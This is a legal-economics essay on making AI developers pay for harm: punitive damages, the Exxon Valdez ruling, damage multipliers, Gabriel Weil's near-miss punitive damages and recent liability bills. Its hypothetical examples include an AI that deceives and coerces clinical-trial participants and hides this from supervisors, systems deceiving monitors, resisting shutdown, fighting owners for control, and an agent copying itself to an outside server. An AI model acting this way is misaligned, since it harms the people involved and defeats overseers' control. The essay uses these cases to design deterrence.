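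An appendix to the paper models a similar case, in which consumers suffer some harm that the firms do not pay for. Since this harm does not change what consumers are willing to buy, the same calculation would work for harm to strangers. Counting the unpaid harm usually strengthens the case for safety training, but not always. A safer product is cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it, which increases the harm that training cannot prevent.

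Who is liable also matters when one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose an app maker with $1m does $20m of harm to strangers. If only the app maker is liable, the victims can recover at most $1m. If the provider is liable too, they can recover all $20m. The provider then has a reason to check the app's safeguards, charge the app maker more or refuse to supply it.

Even a provider that passes on every dollar has a reason to take care. Suppose the developer in the filter example has 10 million subscribers and pays for all $200m of harm. Without the filter, it would have to charge each subscriber an extra $20 a year to cover the damages. With the filter, an extra $4 would cover both the filter and the remaining damages, so the developer could undercut any liable rival that had not built one.

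## The Exxon Valdez award and the rule for multiplying damages

A developer that pays for all the harm its users do has good reason to build a filter, but few injurers pay every time they cause harm. Courts could correct for this by awarding higher damages when an injurer does pay. American courts can already do this with punitive damages, though they mostly use them to condemn bad conduct. The US Supreme Court's fullest attempt to say how large punitive damages should be came in a case about the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

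### From $5bn to $507.5m

The supertanker *Exxon Valdez* left Valdez, Alaska, on the evening of 23 March 1989 with 53 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had completed a 28-day alcohol treatment programme, and his superiors knew this. He had dropped out of the follow-up, and Exxon presented no evidence that it had monitored him after he returned to work. Witnesses testified that he drank at least five double vodkas before sailing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). He left the bridge to do paperwork two minutes before a turn that would have kept the ship off a reef. The officer he left in charge, who had no licence to navigate those waters, missed the turn, and the ship hit the reef and spilled 11 million gallons into Prince William Sound.

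| What Exxon paid, apart from punitive damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean-up | About $2.1bn |
| Settlement with the US and Alaska for environmental harm | At least $900m |
| Voluntary settlements with fishermen, property owners and others | $303m |
| Criminal fine and restitution | $125m |

These payments come to about $3.4bn. In September 1994 a jury added punitive damages of $5bn against Exxon and $5,000 against Hazelwood. Exxon appealed, and nearly five years later it had paid none of the $5bn, according to the campaigning magazine Multinational Monitor (1999). The federal appeals court for the western states eventually cut the award to $2.5bn. In June 2008 five of the eight Supreme Court justices who heard the case limited it to $507.5m, the trial judge's figure for the relevant compensatory damages.

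The punitive award therefore fell by 90%, but Exxon's total bill fell by only a little over half, from about $8.4bn to $3.9bn. Even without any punitive damages, the bill would have been $3.4bn, which would have given other shipowners a strong financial reason to supervise their captains.

### How the Court reached one-to-one

Federal judges largely make the law of accidents at sea, so the Court could write its own rule instead of asking only whether the award violated the Constitution. Justice Souter accepted that most punitive awards are modest but was troubled by their unpredictability. In a large sample of state trials, the median punitive award by a jury was 0.62 times the compensation, but the mean was 2.9 times, because a few awards were enormous.

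Souter doubted that better jury instructions would help, since judges had sentenced criminals inconsistently until they got numerical guidelines. He also rejected a dollar cap, because injuries vary too much and a court cannot choose when to update the figure. He chose instead to limit the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Most states with such a limit used three-to-one, but they applied it even to malicious conduct, while the jury had found Exxon only reckless. Some federal laws triple a victim's damages, but they do so partly to encourage lawsuits, and the victims of this spill did not need that encouragement. Souter started from the median ratio in the studies of past awards, about 0.65 to one, and set the limit a little higher, at one-to-one. The limit applies to maritime cases in which the conduct was reckless but not malicious, earned no profit and was easy to detect.

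Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, conclude that this reasoning lacks a sound scientific basis. Half of all awards exceed the median by definition, so an award above it is not necessarily too high. The median also reflects what juries have done in cases of every kind, not how much a shipowner must expect to lose before it takes enough care. Justice Stevens, who would have kept the $2.5bn award, thought Congress was better placed to choose a ratio. He also pointed out that maritime law denies compensation for some losses that ordinary tort law covers.

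### Harm divided by the chance of paying

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, start from the purpose of deterrence and reach a different rule. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose an accident does harm h and leads to payment with probability q. If the court awards damages D whenever it can, the injurer expects to pay qD for each accident. That equals the harm when

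D = h/q

Compensatory damages make up h of this sum and punitive damages the rest, so the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is (1 − q)/q. If the injurer always pays, q is one and punitive damages should be zero.

In the running example, an accident does $1bn of harm. Suppose the developer pays damages for only one such accident in four. The table shows the developer's precaution spending plus its expected liability, with the cheapest choice in bold.

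| Precaution | Damages of $1bn | Damages of $4bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | **$10m** | $40m |
| Basic | $15m | $30m |
| Extended | $20.5m | **$28m** |
| Exhaustive | $32m | $38m |

With ordinary compensation, the developer takes no precaution. Multiplying damages by four gives it the same costs as a developer that pays $1bn every time, so it chooses extended precaution again.

But the court has to know q, and untraced harms are hard to count. If it believed that one accident in three led to payment, it would award $3bn, and the developer would stop at basic precaution. If it believed the figure was one in ten, it would award $10bn. The developer would still choose extended precaution, but would abandon worthwhile releases earning between $28m and $43m. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) doubts that any jury could reliably make such an estimate.

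By this rule, the *Exxon Valdez* spill was a poor case for punitive damages, because the grounding of a supertanker and the loss of 11 million gallons of oil could not be hidden, and everyone knew who owned the ship. Viscusi adds that large corporate accidents rarely go undetected. But an injurer can also escape payment when its responsibility is known. *Economic Loss, Punitive Damages, and the Exxon Valdez Litigation* points out that the law strictly limits claims by people who lose income without suffering physical damage, which left tens of thousands of the spill's victims without compensation. If their losses were as large as the $507.5m that the trial judge counted, a one-to-one award would have made Exxon pay for both sets of losses, though the Court did not choose the ratio for that reason.

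AI accidents could also be visible but hard to trace to a developer, so the multiplier depends on how often victims can prove who was responsible as well as how often they notice the harm.

### Awards that are too high, or that nobody can pay

If the developer in the example always pays, damages above $6bn lead it to take exhaustive precaution, which costs more than it saves. Damages that exceed the harm but stay below $6bn don't change its precaution, but like the doubled damages considered earlier, they make it abandon some worthwhile releases. Viscusi worries that a company may likewise keep a useful new medicine off the market because it fears one ruinous verdict.

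The multiplier also fails when the firm cannot pay the full award. If only one accident in four leads to payment, the award must be $4bn to correct for that. A developer with $1bn of assets can pay only a quarter of the award, so its expected liability is the same as in the first column of the table, and it still takes no precaution. It would need more than $3.2bn of assets to choose extended precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed attaching punitive damages to near misses, when the developer can still pay.

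A defendant's wealth is otherwise irrelevant to deterrence. Jurors in the Exxon trial could consider the company's finances, and plaintiffs' lawyers often argue that it takes a bigger award to deter a bigger company. Polinsky and Shavell rejected that argument in a later Supreme Court brief, summarised in the Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams*. In the running example, a developer worth $10bn and one worth $400bn face the same choice between spending $18m and risking a $1bn bill. Charging the richer one more would make it overspend on precaution or abandon useful products.

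### Gain, absent victims and punishment

Polinsky and Shavell say punitive damages can be justified even when the injurer is sure to pay, if his gain is the pleasure of hurting someone. The accident model counts any gain to the injurer as a benefit to society, which makes little sense for that kind of gain. Suppose an abuser would pay $5,000 for the satisfaction of publishing a fake sexual image that does $2,000 of harm. Compensatory damages of $2,000 would not stop him, but damages above $5,000 would. English courts can award punitive damages for a related reason, when a defendant expected to make more from the injury than it would owe in compensation. Neither argument fits the Exxon case, because the company gained nothing from the grounding.

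Harm to other victims of the same conduct is another reason to award more than the plaintiff's own loss. Sharkey (2003) proposed that courts treat part of a punitive award as compensation for people who are not in court and for harms spread across society. As Truth on the Market's *‘Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,’ by Catherine M. Sharkey* explains, she was responding to the fact that courts justify punitive damages by the public interest but usually give them to a single plaintiff. Suppose a chatbot leaks the medical records of 1,000 people, doing $2,000 of harm to each, and one of them sues. The court could order the developer to pay $2m, setting aside $1,998,000 for the other 999.

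The developer would have the same incentive as under a multiplier of 1,000. But the court would count actual victims instead of guessing a probability, and the victims would get the money. If some of them later sued for themselves, the developer could pay twice for the same harm, so courts would have to deduct the earlier payments from their claims. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) discusses funds for this purpose, which legislatures, courts or settling parties could create.

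Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, argues that punitive damages are punishment, and that retribution matters as much as deterrence. This account fits court practice better than the multiplier does. American courts generally require outrageous conduct before they award punitive damages. The Exxon trial judge told jurors to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how much harm it did, the defendants' finances and any mitigating facts, but did not list the chance of escaping liability.

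But punishing a company is harder than punishing a person. Polinsky and Shavell point out that shareholders and customers often bear the cost, while the employees at fault go unpunished. Under the jury's award, Hazelwood owed $5,000 and Exxon owed $5 billion. Retribution also does not obviously explain why the plaintiff should keep the money. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* raises this problem about the usual justifications for punitive damages in general.

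Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should drop the requirement of outrageous conduct and award punitive damages whenever the defendant could have escaped liability. If courts keep the requirement, AI developers can avoid paying for much of the harm they carelessly cause. For example, if a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, skips a test, its system might cause thousands of small losses that mostly go untraced. The few victims who find out can recover only their own losses. The developer then pays far less than the harm it caused, and courts can't multiply the damages to account for the untraced losses because its conduct wasn't outrageous.

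### What jurors do with the rule

Even if the law adopted the multiplier, jurors might not apply it. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade gave people personal injury cases that differed only in the probability of detection. The multiplier would require larger punitive awards when detection was less likely, but the awards did not change with the probability. In a second study, substantial majorities rejected policies that raise penalties when detection is unlikely and lower them when it is likely.

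Jurors may not follow the rule even if a judge explains it. Viscusi (2002), in an article also called *Punitive Damages*, tested instructions designed to produce efficient awards and found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow them. He also found that they punished companies for weighing risk against cost. If jurors would treat a developer's written analysis of which precautions are worth their cost as proof of callousness, the developer has a reason not to write the analysis down, and perhaps not to do it at all.

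In the related experiments that Feigenson reviews in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, people broadly agreed on how badly a defendant had behaved but gave erratic sums, and deliberating as a jury made the awards larger and more variable. Vidmar, a researcher at Duke Law School, disputed the case for legal reform that the experimenters built on such results. The Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had paid for part of it. That funding is a good reason to want other researchers to repeat the experiments, though it does not make the results wrong. A judge could also avoid much of the problem of erratic awards by multiplying the damages after the jury had decided who was at fault and how much harm they did.

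### Constitutional limits

Outside maritime law, the main federal limits on punitive damages come from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4m in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court reduced to $2m. BMW had sold roughly 1,000 repainted cars nationwide without telling the buyers, so at $4,000 a car, the jury's punitive award was close to the total harm. The US Supreme Court found even $2m, or 500 times the compensation, grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the penalties for comparable misconduct.

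*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the second test. The Court struck down a punitive award of $145m on top of $1m in compensation, and held that few awards with a ratio of punitive damages to compensation much above single digits would be constitutional. It added that the limit might be one-to-one when compensation is already substantial. The table shows the chance of paying that corresponds to each ratio.

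| Chance that a harm leads to payment | Multiplier needed | Punitive to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1:1 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 3:1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 9:1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99:1 |

A single-digit ratio can correct for underpayment if at least one harm in ten leads to payment. A one-to-one ratio can do so only if at least one in two does. In the running example, where one harm in four leads to payment, a one-to-one limit would allow total damages of $2bn. The developer's expected total cost would then be $20m with either no precaution or basic precaution, so it would have no reason to take even basic precaution.

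In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court said a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, or when outrageous conduct causes only a small economic loss. That leaves more room to multiply damages for a fake video that costs its victim $2,000 than for a $1bn accident. In the Exxon case, the Court thought even a class recovery of about $500m was large enough for the constitutional limit to be a one-to-one ratio.

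In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow in Oregon had won $79.5m in punitive damages. The Court ruled that a state may not use such damages "to punish a defendant for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties" (quoted in Colby 2008), though jurors can still consider harm to other people when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. The ruling is a serious obstacle to Sharkey's proposal, unless courts treat the extra money as compensation instead of punishment. It also threatens the multiplier, because a court that charges $4bn for a $1bn accident is making the defendant pay for accidents whose victims are not parties to the case. A plaintiff could answer that the multiplier is meant to price future risks correctly, but jurors would find it hard to separate that purpose from punishing past harm.

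### Whether punitive damages make firms safer

In a 1998 article, Viscusi tried to measure the effect directly by comparing four states that he treated as having no punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the other 46 states and the District of Columbia. If punitive damages encourage precaution, the four states should be more dangerous.

| Measure | Four states | Rest of the country |
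|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–92 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Share of reporting factories that cut toxic releases | 36% | 36% |
| Accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Deaths from medical misadventures per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Insurance premiums per person | $988 | $1,002 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and most were the opposite of what deterrence would predict. Viscusi then adjusted for population, income, politics and the mix of industries, and separated states by whether firms could insure against punitive damages. He again found no consistent evidence that punitive damages reduced risk, and concluded that courts should stop awarding them against companies in safety and environmental cases.

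The results are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Punitive damages should have the largest effect in states that do not let firms insure against them. Viscusi's adjusted estimate for those states is about 13 more chemical accidents per state, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 300. The average state had about 665 such accidents over the five years, so the data are consistent with punitive damages having prevented two-fifths of them.

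The comparison group is also doubtful. According to the Supreme Court's survey of state law in the Exxon case, Louisiana and Massachusetts allowed punitive damages only where a statute authorised them, just as Washington and New Hampshire did. Yet Viscusi counted Louisiana, with its huge petrochemical industry, among the states that award punitive damages. Companies that sell nationwide cannot easily make a product safer for Ohio than for Michigan, so a Michigan buyer may benefit from verdicts elsewhere. The death rates also include many accidents, such as falls at home, that no company could have prevented.

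Punitive damages are also rare. Juries awarded them in about 6% of the cases that plaintiffs won in large counties in 1992 and 2001. A small effect on a firm's expected liability would be hard to detect in a state's accident totals, even if it mattered a lot to the few firms most likely to face such an award.

Exxon partly funded Viscusi's study while appealing the $5bn verdict. In reply, Luban claimed to find thirteen critical errors in the study's argument, and Eisenberg also responded in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998). Viscusi answered in *Why There Is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) that neither critic had produced any evidence that punitive damages deter. That is a fair point about the evidence, but failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

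Later changes in state law offer a better test, because researchers can compare the same state before and after it limits punitive damages. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) studied trial verdicts and found that caps reduced the size of punitive awards but not how often courts made them. It did not measure accidents. If accidents rose in states that adopted caps, compared with similar states that did not, that would be much stronger evidence of deterrence than Viscusi's original comparison.

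Even a good study of this kind would test punitive damages as American juries award them, mainly for outrageous conduct and in unpredictable amounts. Viscusi notes that no state's reforms had written the economists' criteria into law. The multiplier could therefore work better than existing punitive damages, but AI developers and legislatures have no record of a state using it from which to estimate how much extra precaution it would produce.

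## Punitive damages for near misses: Gabriel Weil's proposal

A damages multiplier can make up for accidents that a developer escapes paying for, but no award after a disaster can take more than the developer owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk of such a catastrophe, while the developer can still pay.

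In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says these catastrophes include human extinction, harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working, and harm too large for any firm or insurer to cover, such as a million deaths.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, supposes that the court also finds that using the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe doing $1tn of harm, which is an expected harm of $2bn. The developer would pay $10m in compensation and $2bn in punitive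 damages. The punitive damages would come to $20m per participant.

The developer presumably would not have released the system without believing that it would do as people intended. Since that belief was wrong, Weil argues, the developer could not have been confident that the failure would be this mild. He compares the punitive damages to the way attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an assault that causes the same injury.

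If every victim sued and won, courts would award no punitive damages under Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier. They would still award them under Weil's rule, because his award replaces damages that the developer could not pay if a larger accident happened.

In the earlier example, a developer worth $380bn would not spend $3bn on a delay that halved the 0.8% chance of a $1tn accident, because the delay would save its owners only about $1.5bn in expected losses. If the developer also expected to pay for the other $620bn of harm through near-miss cases, the delay would save it about $2.5bn more, so it would choose to delay.

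In Weil's example, the court charges for the whole $1tn, including the part that the owners would lose anyway. This somewhat overcharges a very valuable company, but the error is small when the harm is many times the company's value.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the punitive damages for one plaintiff as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

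| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The punitive damages that this plaintiff receives |
| N | The expected harm from disasters too large to compensate |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| CT | All the smaller, compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause |
| EP | How strongly precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the large risk |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the smaller harms |

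The last two terms are elasticities, which compare one percentage change with another. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10tn disaster, so N is $100m. The developer also expects five smaller incidents a year, each causing $2m of harm, so CT is $10m. If all five are equally closely linked to the disaster, the punitive award for each is a fifth of N, or $20m. The award is proportional to the estimated risk of the disaster.

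| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm | Punitive damages per incident | Punitive to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10m | $2m | 1:1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100m | $20m | 10:1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $200m | 100:1 |

Because of the elasticities, the developer pays more for the more alarming incidents. Suppose the system deceives the people monitoring it in three of the five incidents, each with an elasticity of 0.8, and makes a simple mistake in the other two, each with an elasticity of 0.05. The average elasticity is 0.5. The developer then pays punitive damages of $32m for each deception and $2m for each mistake, still $100m in total.

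The result depends on how a court measures CT. Weil defines it as expected harm, but suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system actually did, because the developer would withdraw the system after the failure. This method works if a small failure was almost certain to come first. If the chance of the clinical trial going wrong was only 10%, a $2bn award would give the developer an expected liability of $200m, a tenth of the risk it took. The award would have to be $20bn to make up the difference. Similarly, if only one incident in four led to payment, the $20m awards in the table would have to be $80m.

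### Fewer small incidents, same large risk

Developers might get rid of the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil told AXRP that this worries him, and he designed the formula partly to prevent it.

The developer in the example might consider two precautions. A filter would cost $5m a year and prevent four of the five small incidents, but would not reduce the risk of disaster. Better containment would cost $40m a year and halve the risk of disaster, but would not prevent any of the small incidents.

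| What the developer pays per incident | Yearly saving from the filter | Yearly saving from containment |
|---|---|---|
| $2m compensation | $8m | $0 |
| $2m compensation plus a flat $20m | $88m | $0 |
| $2m compensation plus Weil's formula | $8m | $50m |

Under the first two rules, the developer buys only the filter. Under Weil's formula it buys both, because the filter doesn't reduce its total punitive damages. With the filter alone, it would owe the whole $100m for the one remaining incident.

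The formula works this way only if the court knows about the filter and recalculates. A jury that saw one incident and remembered an earlier $20m award for a similar one might well award $20m again, and the developer would then have saved $80m by hiding the symptoms.

### Strict liability, insurance and the value of a life

The plaintiff has to establish liability before a court can consider punitive damages. Under negligence, that means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably safe. Courts also rarely ask whether the developer should have released the system at all.

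Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He thinks this fits existing doctrine, but he does not expect courts to do it unless someone persuades them of the danger. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury enough to hurt the people it is meant to protect. That objection is stronger when the goal is to compensate people than when it is to deter developers, which is Weil's main aim.

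His other large proposal is compulsory insurance. The required coverage would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if it could afford a policy that an insurer was willing to sell, or if its investors put up enough money to cover the same losses. This helps with developers who don't believe in the risk, since the threat of damages means little to a company that thinks an accident is impossible. An insurer would probably be more cautious because its own money is at stake.

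But an insurer charges only for what it might have to pay. Some states do not let firms insure against punitive damages, so policies there would not cover the award that reflects the risk of catastrophe. A law that adopted both of Weil's proposals would have to change that rule.

Weil would also change how courts value a death. In almost every state, survivors can recover what they lost when a relative died, but nobody can recover what the life was worth to the person who lived it. If a court applied this rule literally to a sudden and painless human extinction, damages would be zero, because no survivors would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do that. He suggests a figure like the roughly $10m per life that US regulators use.

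Finally, he would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentive would not change, but a person with a $100,000 injury would no longer collect the full $20m. The plaintiff would need to keep enough to make the difficult part of the case worth proving.

### Robin Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was large and little harm if it was small. He reasoned that because many things would have to go wrong to cause such a disaster, there would probably be many near misses for each actual disaster.

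His formula is

D = (M + H) × F^K

where D is the total damages and H is the harm to the victims. K (Hanson writes N) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven concern the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. Lawmakers would choose M and F.

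If M is $1m and F is 2, an incident that causes $2m of harm costs the developer $3m when none of the conditions is present, $48m with four, and $768m with all eight. If F is 3, the same incident costs $243m with four conditions and $19.7bn with all eight. The checklist therefore moves the problem of estimating the risk from juries to whoever chooses F.

Weil says that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but doubts that the checklist would limit it much. Several of the conditions are matters of degree, and there is no obvious reason to count them equally. The formula also leaves out how often incidents happen, so a developer could reduce its bill by preventing small incidents, as with the flat charge above. Weil does accept that a legislature could require a fixed formula if someone found one that tracked the risk and was easy to apply.

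Weil's formula awards nothing when the plaintiff's compensatory damages are zero. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server and its developer shut it down before it did any damage, the episode would reveal a serious risk but produce no award. Hanson's formula also requires an injury, so it would award nothing in this case either. Its advantage is that even a trivial injury would cost the developer at least M, multiplied for each condition met.

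Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the idea "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply, also called *Foom Liability*, says its writer first thought the idea amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely pause. It proposes that the most ambitious developers carry insurance for $10bn to $100bn of damages.

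### Disasters without warning

Courts can award these damages only if a smaller incident comes before the catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it.

Weil answers that near misses don't have to happen for the rule to work, as long as developers expect that they might. If the rule worked perfectly, developers would take so much care to avoid punitive damages that courts would rarely award them. He also gives reasons to expect near misses. A system might care only about finishing its clinical trial and not mind getting caught afterwards, or it might try to take control of its servers and fail. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme would not reduce risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

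Under Weil's formula, the award grows as warning incidents become rarer, until developers can no longer pay it. If the expected yearly harm is $100m and the developer expects one incident a year, the award is $100m. If it expects one a century, the award is $10bn, which Weil gave in 2024 as roughly the limit of existing insurance policies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts what insurers could feasibly cover at about $20bn. At one incident every thousand years, the award would be $100bn, and most developers would be judgment-proof again. Near-miss damages therefore move the point at which liability fails, in some cases very far, but do not remove it.

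### Estimating a tiny probability

Jurors would have to quantify the risk of a disaster that has never happened. In the experiments described earlier, jurors ignored the probability of detection even though the multiplier depends on it, and they may handle the probability of a catastrophe no better.

Weil proposes that experts build the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to disaster, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would try if it could. If those are 1% and 0.1%, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000, and a $10tn disaster adds $100m to N. The sum over the routes they examine is a minimum, because they may have missed some. They would also look for warning signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown and collusion with other AI systems.

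The relevant estimate is the one a reasonable developer would have made when it trained or released the system. It reflects what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a company would not avoid punitive damages by refusing to run tests. In his explanatory post, Weil says experts should not raise their estimate because an incident has since occurred. Elsewhere he counts the information from the incident as an advantage juries have over regulators. The two positions are compatible if the incident shows what proper testing would have found. Still, jurors who have just heard how a system deceived its monitors will struggle to imagine how safe it looked beforehand.

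Weil is not very worried about erratic awards. Developers respond to what they expect to pay on average, so juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little. But estimates of tiny probabilities tend to be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and these errors don't cancel out. If the correct award is $20m, and half of juries set the risk ten times too low and half ten times too high, they will award $2m or $200m. The average is $101m, about five times the correct award. Judges could reduce this error by taking a middle estimate from several experts instead of letting the jury choose between two.

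Weil also points out that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, depends on some estimate of the risk's size. But the estimate matters more for near-miss damages. A regulator whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten may still require the right test, if the test is cheap enough to be worth running at either level of risk. The same error would make near-miss damages ten times too high or too low.

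### Whether a court could award them

Courts usually require outrageous conduct before awarding punitive damages, which rules them out for a developer that is merely strictly liable. Weil thinks judges have the power to drop this requirement but probably won't. He notes that judges did not adopt the rule proposed by Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prominent than he is.

A state legislature could drop it by statute. The statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy part of the constitutional due process requirement. It would not obviously solve the problem of ratios, because the 10:1 award in the example is already at the edge of what the Supreme Court normally allows, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation.

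In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law, not only AI cases. Weil expects the wider effects to be small because regulation already displaces most tort claims in other fields with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power.

### Developers out of reach

A developer with no assets in the United States can ignore an American judgment, and one that dislikes the rule can move abroad. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits this may not be feasible. A charge of $100m a year would be unlikely to drive a large developer out of the country. But if its system had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing the $10tn disaster, the charge would be $10bn a year, so the developers with the riskiest systems would have the most reason to leave.

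Public funds could compensate the victims of foreign developers, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such schemes let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Developers would then invest even less in precaution.

Liability also doesn't cover some of the harm from racing. If a company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, the leading developer may cut back on precautions to stay ahead and then cause an accident. Weil accepts that no court would hold the company that published the model responsible. Damages would also do little if a government took over the leading developers, since governments are usually immune from such suits and officials respond more to politics than to money.

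### Charging before anything goes wrong

Trout doubts that near-miss damages would make developers more careful, even if courts awarded them. Incidents clearly linked to catastrophe may be hard to find, and developers would learn little from the resulting awards about what to fix. A company might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers in advance, with a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk. The government would cover the disasters that private insurers could not. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted.

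With the same estimate of risk as before, the developer would pay $100m every year whether or not anything went wrong. This makes the fee much better suited to disasters that come without warning, and it needs no change to the law on punitive damages. The fee would improve precaution only if the survey results could be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If it rose only with the amount of computing power, it would encourage developers to build smaller models rather than safer ones.

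Weil makes a similar objection to taxes on AI. He argues that nobody can reliably measure a system's risk before it is released, whereas a failure reveals a good deal about it. His own formula needs the same measurement, but a jury makes it later, with a specific failure to investigate. Taxes and punitive damages could be combined if courts deducted the taxes from any later award, so that developers would not pay twice for the same risk.

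### Bills that take up part of the scheme

Weil's proposal had changed little by February 2026, when he gave a talk at Harvard. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he still combined strict liability, insurance that rises with a model's capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Legislators have shown more interest in strict liability than in these punitive damages.

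Weil publicly supported a 2025 Rhode Island bill to make developers liable for accidental harm, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). A Senate committee recommended holding it for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Representatives introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), in February 2026. It would make even a careful developer liable when its system did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a person did it, and neither the user nor a company that had modified the system was at fault. The developer would not be liable if the system had met the standard expected of a human doing the same job.

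The developer in the clinical trial would almost certainly owe the participants their $10m under this bill, because a person who deceived and coerced patients would be liable. But the bill does not provide for the other $2bn or require insurance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that the campaign group offers to state legislatures. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants, but makes developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, not for near misses. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1bn of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The clinical trial, with 100 people ill, would not qualify.

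This would strengthen deterrence for accidents costing between about $1bn and the most the developer can pay. Above that, the developer couldn't pay for all the harm, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. A clause that lets a state attorney general seek civil penalties might help a little. These penalties are normally limited to $5m per violation, but that limit doesn't apply where critical infrastructure is involved. If an AI agent shut down a power grid for an hour and did little lasting damage, a court could in principle set a penalty that reflected how much worse the harm might have been.

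Congress has begun to consider liability too. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the draft SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The system in the clinical trial took such actions, so a rule like this could produce the lawsuits that Weil's punitive damages depend on.

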